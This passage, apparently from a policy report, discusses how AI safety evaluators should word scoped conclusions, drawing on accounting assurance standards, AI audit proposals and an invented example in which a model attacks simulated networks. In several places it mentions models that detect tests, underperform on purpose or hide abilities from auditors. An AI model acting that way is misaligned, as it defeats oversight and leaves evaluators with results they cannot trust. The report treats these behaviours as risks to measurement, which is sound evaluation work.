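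Patel thinks part of the problem is that the laboratory knows which parts of the product it tested thoroughly, but buyers see only the word "certified". Few buyers open the documents that contain the details. The study doesn't estimate how often certificates mislead buyers, so the paperclip case shows only that such failures are possible. Still, Common Criteria has published requirements and accredited laboratories, so AI evaluators shouldn't expect a pass criterion alone to stop people from reading too much into their results.

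### How AI reports compare

Several of the AI reports resemble one of these older forms but would break some of its rules.

| AI report | Closest older form | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's ten runs of Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated network | Agreed-upon procedures | AISI also interpreted the result, writing that the model was "at least capable of" attacking small networks |
| METR's finding of "very low" takeover risk from OpenAI's models | Reasonable assurance | METR chose its own criteria and relied on answers it could not verify |
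| METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic's argument on automated research | Assurance on a company's statement | METR judged the conclusion and the company's evidence for it separately |
| Apollo's statement on Claude Opus 4.6 | Disclaimer | Apollo had no agreed criteria, so an accountant might have refused the job |
| ORCAA's finding that HireVue's assessments "work as advertised" | Reasonable assurance | ORCAA relied largely on documents and interviews |

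This comparison helps identify wording that implies more assurance than the work supports. "Work as advertised" sounds like an accountant's positive opinion, but the kind of work ORCAA did would support limited assurance at most. The differences don't show that the AI evaluators were wrong, and readers learned more from METR's separate verdicts than they would have from a single opinion.

### Where the comparison breaks down

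An AI model may behave differently when it detects a test, whereas accounts don't change when an auditor examines them. The closest parallel in accounting is a manager who hides fraud, and that risk is one reason auditors must look for signs of deliberate misstatement.

AI systems also change faster than most things auditors examine. A Common Criteria evaluation can take months or years, and Patel warns that for software with weekly updates, the certified version may be long out of date when the certificate is issued. Products with machine-learning components are harder still to certify, because nobody can list everything they might do and each change to the weights creates a new version. Patel recommends that certified products include a command users can run to check whether they have the certified configuration. AI developers could do something similar by publishing an identifier for the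 exact model and safeguards in use, so customers could check whether a report still applied.

An accountant who misuses these forms can face professional discipline, because accountants need a licence and must follow an ethics code. No equivalent body licenses or disciplines AI evaluators. The IAASB lets other professionals use its assurance standard if they follow equally demanding rules, but evaluators would first have to write such rules and find someone to enforce them. Even Common Criteria laboratories, which need accreditation, are chosen and paid by the vendors whose products they test, and Patel cites economists who argue that this weakens the checks.

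A more basic problem with using agreed-upon procedures as a model for public reports is that the public never agreed to the procedures. The client confirms that they suit its purpose, and the accountant can ask other readers to confirm this. Accountants may also restrict who receives the report if outsiders could misunderstand it. A developer and an evaluator may both know that a benchmark is weak evidence about real attacks, but a newspaper reader probably doesn't. A regulator could agree to the procedures on the public's behalf, as in one of the IAASB's sample reports, or evaluators could publish their planned tests for comment.

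### Should accountants evaluate AI?

Some accountants see AI evaluation as a natural extension of their work. The Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* argues that US certified public accountants (CPAs) have the credibility and skills for it. They must be independent of the companies they check, and they follow standards that, according to Carrie Kostelec of the American Institute of CPAs, have "gone through due process". Their teams also need expertise in the subject, which for AI includes computer code and data security.

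The article comes from the accountants' professional body, whose members would gain from the work. Accountants don't have to be experts in everything, because the IAASB's standards let them use specialists, such as a chemist who measures toxins in grain. A firm could hire virologists or hackers in the same way. IAASB (2026) has amended its rules on outside experts with effect from December.

The accountants in the article also admit that they lack what the assurance standard requires. The article says there is "no comprehensive framework" for deciding what to measure. Richard Jackson of the accounting firm EY says auditors have to supplement existing frameworks themselves. Danielle Supkis Cheek of the accounting software company Caseware describes a "scope negotiation" that starts with the vendor considering which risks it wants to address. That may be practical for an ordinary business system,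 but it would let an AI developer influence the criteria for judging its own model.

Accountants could contribute most where criteria already exist. They could check whether a developer followed its published safety policy, kept complete test records, and gave evaluators the access it promised. Those checks would catch some false claims without requiring anyone to decide how dangerous a model can acceptably be. Accountants are also careful about what they call this work. Supkis Cheek prefers "assurance over AI" to "AI audits", but Caseware calls its document an "evaluation report" because "assurance" is often a regulated term.

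## What should a scoped or conditional statement contain?

Accountants have rules about which words to avoid when no standard exists, but AI evaluators also need to know what to write instead. Between August 2025 and November 2026, several groups proposed what to include in a scoped statement, a conclusion limited to a named system, configuration, test, risk and date. The proposals overlap on basic facts such as the model's version, but differ on what else the evaluator should specify, such as the meaning of a score, the type of claim or the decision the evidence should inform.

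### Fixing the meaning of a score in advance

The most detailed proposal, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues set out its 28 reporting criteria after consulting 23 experts from government, AI companies, universities and civil society. A grader gives a developer's report one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets.

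One criterion addresses the missing pass mark by requiring the developer to state whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has, or lacks, a capability of concern. For full credit, the developer must also give the score ranges that would count as such evidence, justify them, and say whether it chose them before or after the test.

The paper illustrates this with a hypothetical multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting, on which science undergraduates score 60%. Before the test, the developer registers with an outside body how it will interpret the model's score. A score below 60% would be strong evidence against expert-level ability, because the questions are probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work. A score of 60% or more would be only minor evidence of that ability and would call for further testing.

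Anthropic did much the same for its virology tests, but it lowered the threshold for its virus-protocol trial when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6. If the criterion applied to that trial, Anthropic would have to say whether it lowered the threshold before or after seeing the results.

Other criteria cover matters that developers rarely report. Developers should name the findings that would have proved their conclusion wrong, describe notable disagreements about what the results mean, and say how long staff had to interpret the results before release. They may leave out dangerous details if they show those details to an independent body, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and include that body's confirmation in the report.

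McCaslin and colleagues grade only the quality of reporting. A developer could run a weak test on a dangerous model and still get full marks by describing both clearly, so they warn against using the grades to judge whether a model is safe. The first version of their grading scheme covers only benchmarks, and would need additions to cover red-teaming and trials with human participants.

### Matching the test to the claim

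OpenAI's May 2026 playbook starts from the kind of claim the evaluator wants to make and distinguishes three kinds, each of which needs a different set-up.

| Claim | Set-up that can support it | Risk of using another set-up |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do a task when testers get the best out of it | The strongest tools, scaffold and budget that a capable user would reasonably have | A basic scaffold makes the model look weaker than it is |
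| Model A does better than model B | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared scaffold or a fixed set of them | Extra effort on one model looks like extra ability |
| The safeguards withstand a certain kind of attacker | The strongest credible attack by that attacker, within a stated budget | Simple prompts miss what a skilled attacker would find |

This division helps because a set-up can suit one claim but not another. METR uses a small set of standard scaffolds for its time horizons, which makes models easier to compare but may understate what a particular model could do with tools made for it. If an evaluator reports only a score, readers have to guess which claim it supports.

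OpenAI sells the models that these evaluators test, and some of its wording needs care. It gives the example of claiming that safeguards are "sufficient" against an attack. An evaluator can show that safeguards stopped a given attack, but calling them "sufficient" also implies that somebody has decided how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI also lists estimating a "capability ceiling" as a possible claim, although even strong elicitation normally gives only a lower bound.

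OpenAI also asks evaluators of its models to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own coding agent. That is reasonable for estimating what users could do, since many will use Codex. Using only Codex might be less fair when comparing OpenAI's models with a rival's. On the whole, the advice doesn't favour OpenAI, because stronger elicitation tends to make its models look more dangerous.

The larger gap concerns misalignment. OpenAI says in a footnote that it does not try to settle how outsiders should evaluate claims about a model's tendencies. Evaluators can use its list of validity checks to look for deliberate underperformance, but they get little help deciding what to conclude when an alignment test finds no misalignment. Apollo faced that problem with Claude Opus 4.6.

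### How hard did the auditors look?

Even a well-matched test doesn't show readers how much the evaluators took on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate this. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate models and could gain from more auditing.

| Level | Time and access | Confidence it supports | What auditors could still miss |
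|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks. Auditors can query several versions of a model, turn some safeguards off, and see limited internal information | They found no glaring problems in one system, but relied heavily on the company's word | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, undisclosed systems, and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months. Auditors get partial access to the model's workings, samples of logs, internal safety arguments and interviews across the company | They checked most claims against direct evidence in the areas they sampled | Problems elsewhere, hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud |
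| AAL-3, high | Several years. Auditors get full access to all models, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | Their conclusions about the whole company are highly likely to be true | Extremely sophisticated deception or compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Several independent teams use tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Their conclusions hold even if the company is trying hard to deceive them | Entirely new methods of evasion and unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |

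In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the best of existing practice and AAL-2 a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible. They roughly estimated that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year.

An assurance level describes how confident auditors are in their conclusions, not how safe the company is. Auditors could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. So a company that advertised an "AAL-3 audit" without the audit's findings would tell customers nothing about its risks.

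The level also cannot replace the details of the test. The paper's example of an AAL-1 conclusion gives the length of the evaluation and the type of access, then states, "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". Readers don't know which version the auditors tested, whether its safeguards were on, how many tasks they tried, or what success rate counts as "reliably". An auditor who ran only three weak tests could truthfully write the same sentence.

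Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, address a more basic case, in which the evaluator cannot see enough to judge. Their prototype gives a whole AI system one of four ratings:

1. Inadequate access to perform the evaluation.
2. Adequate access, but the system falls short of baseline expectations.
3. The system meets baseline expectations, without evidence that it meets best practices.
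4. The system meets best practices and the industry's most advanced standards.

Making inadequate access the lowest rating removes an incentive for companies to withhold records. Without that rating, a company that withheld its records might get no grade at all, which could look neutral. But the ranking can be unfair when the company is not to blame. An evaluator who runs out of time would have to rank a possibly excellent system below one with known faults, so the rating should include the reason access was inadequate.

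The other ratings transfer less easily to dangerous capabilities. Kim and colleagues drew their baseline and best practices from earlier literature and their own experience building AI systems. They tried the prototype on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's system for allocating housing assistance. Nobody has comparable best practices for deciding how much help with a virus is acceptable.

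### The narrowest claim that the evidence supports

In November 2026, Palia and colleagues proposed that evaluators first record the proposed decision, such as releasing a product, and the exact claim that would justify it. Evaluators then state whether the evidence supports, partly supports, does not support or contradicts that claim, or leaves it undetermined.

These categories separate conclusions that people often confuse, such as that a claim lacks adequate support and that the evidence contradicts it. METR's May 2026 review reached only the first conclusion about Anthropic's claim of very low risk, but a single grade of "weak" could have meant either.

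The evaluators then state the narrowest claim that the evidence supports. Palia and colleagues say that evaluators should not "manufacture" a threshold from a score when no defensible one exists. For example, a developer whose model scored 60% should not afterwards announce that danger begins at 65%. The record must instead include the name of the person who accepts the remaining uncertainty and why that person finds it tolerable.

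The full template has 13 categories, and evaluators may mark a field "not assessed" or "withheld" if they explain the consequences. Palia and colleagues wrote it for AI products that use tools and company data, so it covers permissions in more detail than a test of a bare model needs. They warn that it could become "compliance theater" if organisations reward people for completing the form rather than for reasoning well.

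### What official guidance covers

Governments have so far said more about how to run tests than about what conclusions the results support. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft in January 2026 that includes a section on analysing and reporting results. According to ExecutiveGov, the draft advises evaluators to quantify uncertainty, qualify their claims and avoid overgeneralising. The draft covers only automated benchmarks, which NIST acknowledges cannot meet every aim of an evaluation.

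A second NIST publication, *New Report*, lists three common faults in how people analyse and report benchmarks: relying on unstated assumptions, confusing different notions of performance, and measuring uncertainty badly. For instance, a model's success rate on the 20 tasks in a test is a different quantity from its success rate on all similar tasks, and evaluators know much less about the second.

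Other official documents leave much of the problem unresolved. NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government AI institutes, excludes interpreting results and testing safeguards from its best-practice document. NIST is consulting on its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which concerns the help a model adds. It is also consulting on a method for organisations that design their own tests, described in ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

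### A combined list of contents

No single proposal covers everything a reader needs. Together they suggest eleven items.

| Item | What the evaluator should state | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | The model, its exact build, its instructions, tools and permissions | OpenAI; Palia and colleagues |
| Safeguards | Which filters, monitors and refusals were on during the test | McCaslin and colleagues; OpenAI |
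| Claim | The risk and type of attacker, whether the claim concerns ability, safeguards or a comparison, and which result would have contradicted it | McCaslin and colleagues; OpenAI |
| Tasks | Their number and type, an example, and their relation to real harm | McCaslin and colleagues |
| Elicitation and budget | Prompts, scaffold, further training, attempts, tokens, time and cost | OpenAI |
| Result with uncertainty | Successes and attempts, a range, and the assumptions behind the range | McCaslin and colleagues; NIST |
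| Validity checks | How evaluators looked for cheating, refusals, leaked answers, faulty tasks and test awareness, and what they did about confirmed cases | OpenAI |
| Assumptions | Each assumption, where it came from and who verified it, if anyone did | Brundage and colleagues; Palia and colleagues |
| Exclusions | The risks, attackers, versions and uses that the test did not cover | Palia and colleagues |
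| Terms of engagement | Who paid, who chose the scope, how much time and access the evaluators had, and who could change the text | Brundage and colleagues |
| End of validity | The date or events after which readers should stop relying on the conclusion | Brundage and colleagues; Palia and colleagues |

The system entry needs more than a model's name because a developer can change the risk without changing the model, for example by giving it a new tool, relaxing a filter or sending some users' requests to a different version. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift. They also warn that auditors may test a company's best-behaved product and miss a riskier one that it uses internally. The exclusions should therefore list other systems that readers might expect the conclusion to cover.

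Evaluators often omit uncertainty. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. When a source in their own survey left out details such as the number of attempts or the attacker's access, they kept only a narrower claim from it. Officials could apply the same rule, which would give evaluators a reason to report every item on the list. Ulurmak and Kurban also recommend reporting evidence on capability, robustness and governance separately, because a single safety score could hide a bad result in one area behind a good result in another.

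The last item on the list is the least settled. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to flag or downgrade a conclusion automatically when an important assumption stops being true. They suggest reviewing slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, and again after events such as releases or serious incidents, while monitoring a model's behaviour continuously. But they acknowledge that nobody agrees on how large a change should trigger a new assessment. Some statements would expire before anyone read them if every small update ended their validity, but developers could make large changes and still rely on an old result if only a new model name did.

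### Rewriting an overclaim

Suppose an evaluator tests an invented system, Model X, records no successes in 100 attempts and writes, "The model is safe against cyber misuse." A scoped statement based on the same test might read:

> From 9 to 20 November 2026, evaluators tested whether Model X (build 1103), with its safeguards off, could take over a small company's network without human help. It failed in all 100 attempts, five on each of 20 simulated networks without active defenders. Each attempt used the evaluators' own scaffold and had a limit of 50 million tokens. Another model succeeded in 31 of 100 attempts under the same conditions. The 95% upper limit on Model X's success rate is 3% if all attempts were independent, and 14% if attempts on the same network always succeed or fail together. Both figures assume that the 20 networks are typical of small networks without active defenders.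 The results count strongly against a success rate above about one in seven on such networks, with these tools and this token limit. The evaluators read all 100 records and found no refusals or faulty tasks. In six, the model mentioned that it might be in a test. The developer said that it had not trained the model to underperform, but the evaluators could not verify this. They did not test the safeguards, phishing, the discovery of new software flaws, help for human attackers, or attacks on defended networks. The evaluators received no payment and chose the tasks themselves. The developer checked the text for confidential details and removed nothing. The conclusion applies only to this build, and it lapses if the developer changes the model or its tools, if users become able to retrain it, or if anyone shows that it can take over such networks more often.

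*From "safe" to a success rate.* The evaluators measured how often the model succeeded, but nobody had decided what rate would be acceptable. The new wording keeps the measurement and leaves that decision to someone with the authority to make it. It also replaces an implied rate of zero with the highest rates consistent with the data, calculated with the formula for zero successes.

*Two upper limits.* The 3% figure is right if the 100 attempts are separate pieces of evidence. But the five attempts on each network may fail for the same reason, like prompts written from one template, which would leave only 20 separate pieces. The right number is probably between 20 and 100. Evaluators who don't know where should base their conclusion on the more cautious limit, calculated from 20, as in the statement.

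A scoped statement should name the task the evaluators tested, such as taking over a small network, rather than "cyber misuse", which includes many things they never tried. A model that cannot run a whole attack might still write convincing phishing emails or help an expert with one difficult step. The statement should list such untested abilities as exclusions, so that the developer knows what to test next.

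*Safeguards off.* Testing without safeguards gives stronger evidence about ability but none about how well the safeguards work, so the statement excludes them.

The other model's 31 successes are a positive control. They show that the networks could be taken over and that the scaffold worked for at least one model. They do not prove that the scaffold suited Model X equally well, so the conclusion still states the tools and budget.

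*Checks and assumptions.* The statement addresses refusals, faulty tasks and deliberate underperformance because each could explain 100 failures. Cheating matters little here because it would inflate the number of successes, and there were none. The model's six remarks about a possible test give only a minimum count of how often it recognised one. The statement separates the developer's assurance about training from the evaluators' own findings because readers may trust the two differently.

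*Dates, terms and the final conditions.* "The model is safe" has no end date, so people could easily keep citing it after the version it described has been replaced. Details about payment and review help readers judge whether the developer could have influenced the wording. The record of 100 failures will remain true, but as tools improve, it will become a poorer guide to what people can do with the model.

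### Can conditions empty a claim?

Some conditional claims have so many conditions that readers learn little from them about the real world. For example, "The model poses little risk, provided that its safeguards work and attackers lack other resources" assumes nearly everything a reader wanted to know. A critic could make the same objection to the rewritten statement.

Conditions that describe the test are different from assumptions that might be false. The token limit narrows the Model X result but doesn't make it less certain, because the evaluators know what limit they set. Relying on the developer's assurance does make the result less certain. Each unverified assumption can lower how confident a reader should be in the conclusion.

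Evaluators can strengthen a claim by checking its assumptions, because the conclusion no longer depends on conditions they have confirmed. The AALs describe how auditors might do this with increasing access. At AAL-1, auditors mostly accept what a company says about its internal tests. At AAL-2, they repeat a sample of those tests and check that the version they examined is the one the company deployed. At AAL-3, they also use records of computing power to look for undisclosed training runs.

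Someone could also prove the rewritten statement wrong, despite its conditions. If another team gave Model X the same tools and budget and it took control of 40 of 100 similar networks, that result would be strong evidence against the conclusion about one in seven.

### Do people read the conditions?

Long lists of conditions can become boilerplate, especially if evaluators copy the same warnings into every report. A developer can then quote one favourable sentence without the limits stated several pages away.

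Putting the main limits in the headline would tell people who read nothing else what the test covered. For Model X, the headline could be: "In 100 attempts with its safeguards off, Model X never took over a simulated small-company network. Evaluators did not test other kinds of hacking." The full list of limits could follow for regulators and other evaluators, who need it to check or repeat the work.

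Specific questions also make boilerplate harder to write. McCaslin and colleagues replaced vague prompts, such as whether a report describes how the developer built the test, with questions about details such as the question writers' experience. They wrote sample answers and found that many needed only a few sentences. Palia and colleagues propose that evaluators link important statements to evidence that a reviewer can inspect, so that filling in a box is not enough.

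There is little evidence that any of this improves understanding. McCaslin and colleagues had five people score two reports with a late draft of their criteria to check that graders would be consistent, then clarified the wording. Kim and colleagues interviewed six experts about their prototype after a ten-minute presentation and called the evidence exploratory. Neither group tested whether an official or journalist draws the right conclusion from a qualified statement. Palia and colleagues say the effect of their record on practice is still an open question.

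Some press accounts of METR's evaluations kept the main conditions, and others dropped them. A short account can therefore include the main limits, but we cannot tell from the coverage how often readers notice or remember them. Researchers could find out by giving one group of readers the overclaim and another the scoped statement, then asking both groups whether the test had covered phishing.

### When someone needs a yes or no

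A minister or company executive who has to decide whether to allow a release may not find a page of conditions useful. If evaluators give no verdict, people with less expertise may reach their own, perhaps by treating the absence of an alarming result as approval.

Evaluators can give a yes or no answer if the question is narrow enough. For example, they can say that Model X did not take over any of the 20 networks, and that the test does not show the model is safe against cyber misuse. A decision-maker who had planned to rely on the broader claim of safety then knows that it needs other support, such as further tests or restrictions on hacking requests.

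*Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers from the research institute Stanford HAI, suggests a quick way to reach such answers, which is to ask what someone claims, what they tested, and whether the two match. Its example is GPQA, a respected set of science questions whose results people often use to make inflated claims about AI's ability to reason. Policymakers can ask these questions without knowing how to run a benchmark, though they may need an expert to judge whether the test matches the claim.

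Whether the results are sufficient can also depend on the decision. The results for Model X might be enough for a developer to shift its attention from attacks on small networks to phishing, but they would be a poor basis for publishing the model's weights, since anyone could then retrain the model and the statement would no longer apply. A single label of "safe" or "unsafe" would hide this difference.

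Evaluators may still have an opinion on whether the developer should release the model, and officials may want to hear it. Evaluators can give that opinion separately from their measurements and state how much risk they consider acceptable. An official who accepts less risk could then reject the recommendation and still use the measurements.
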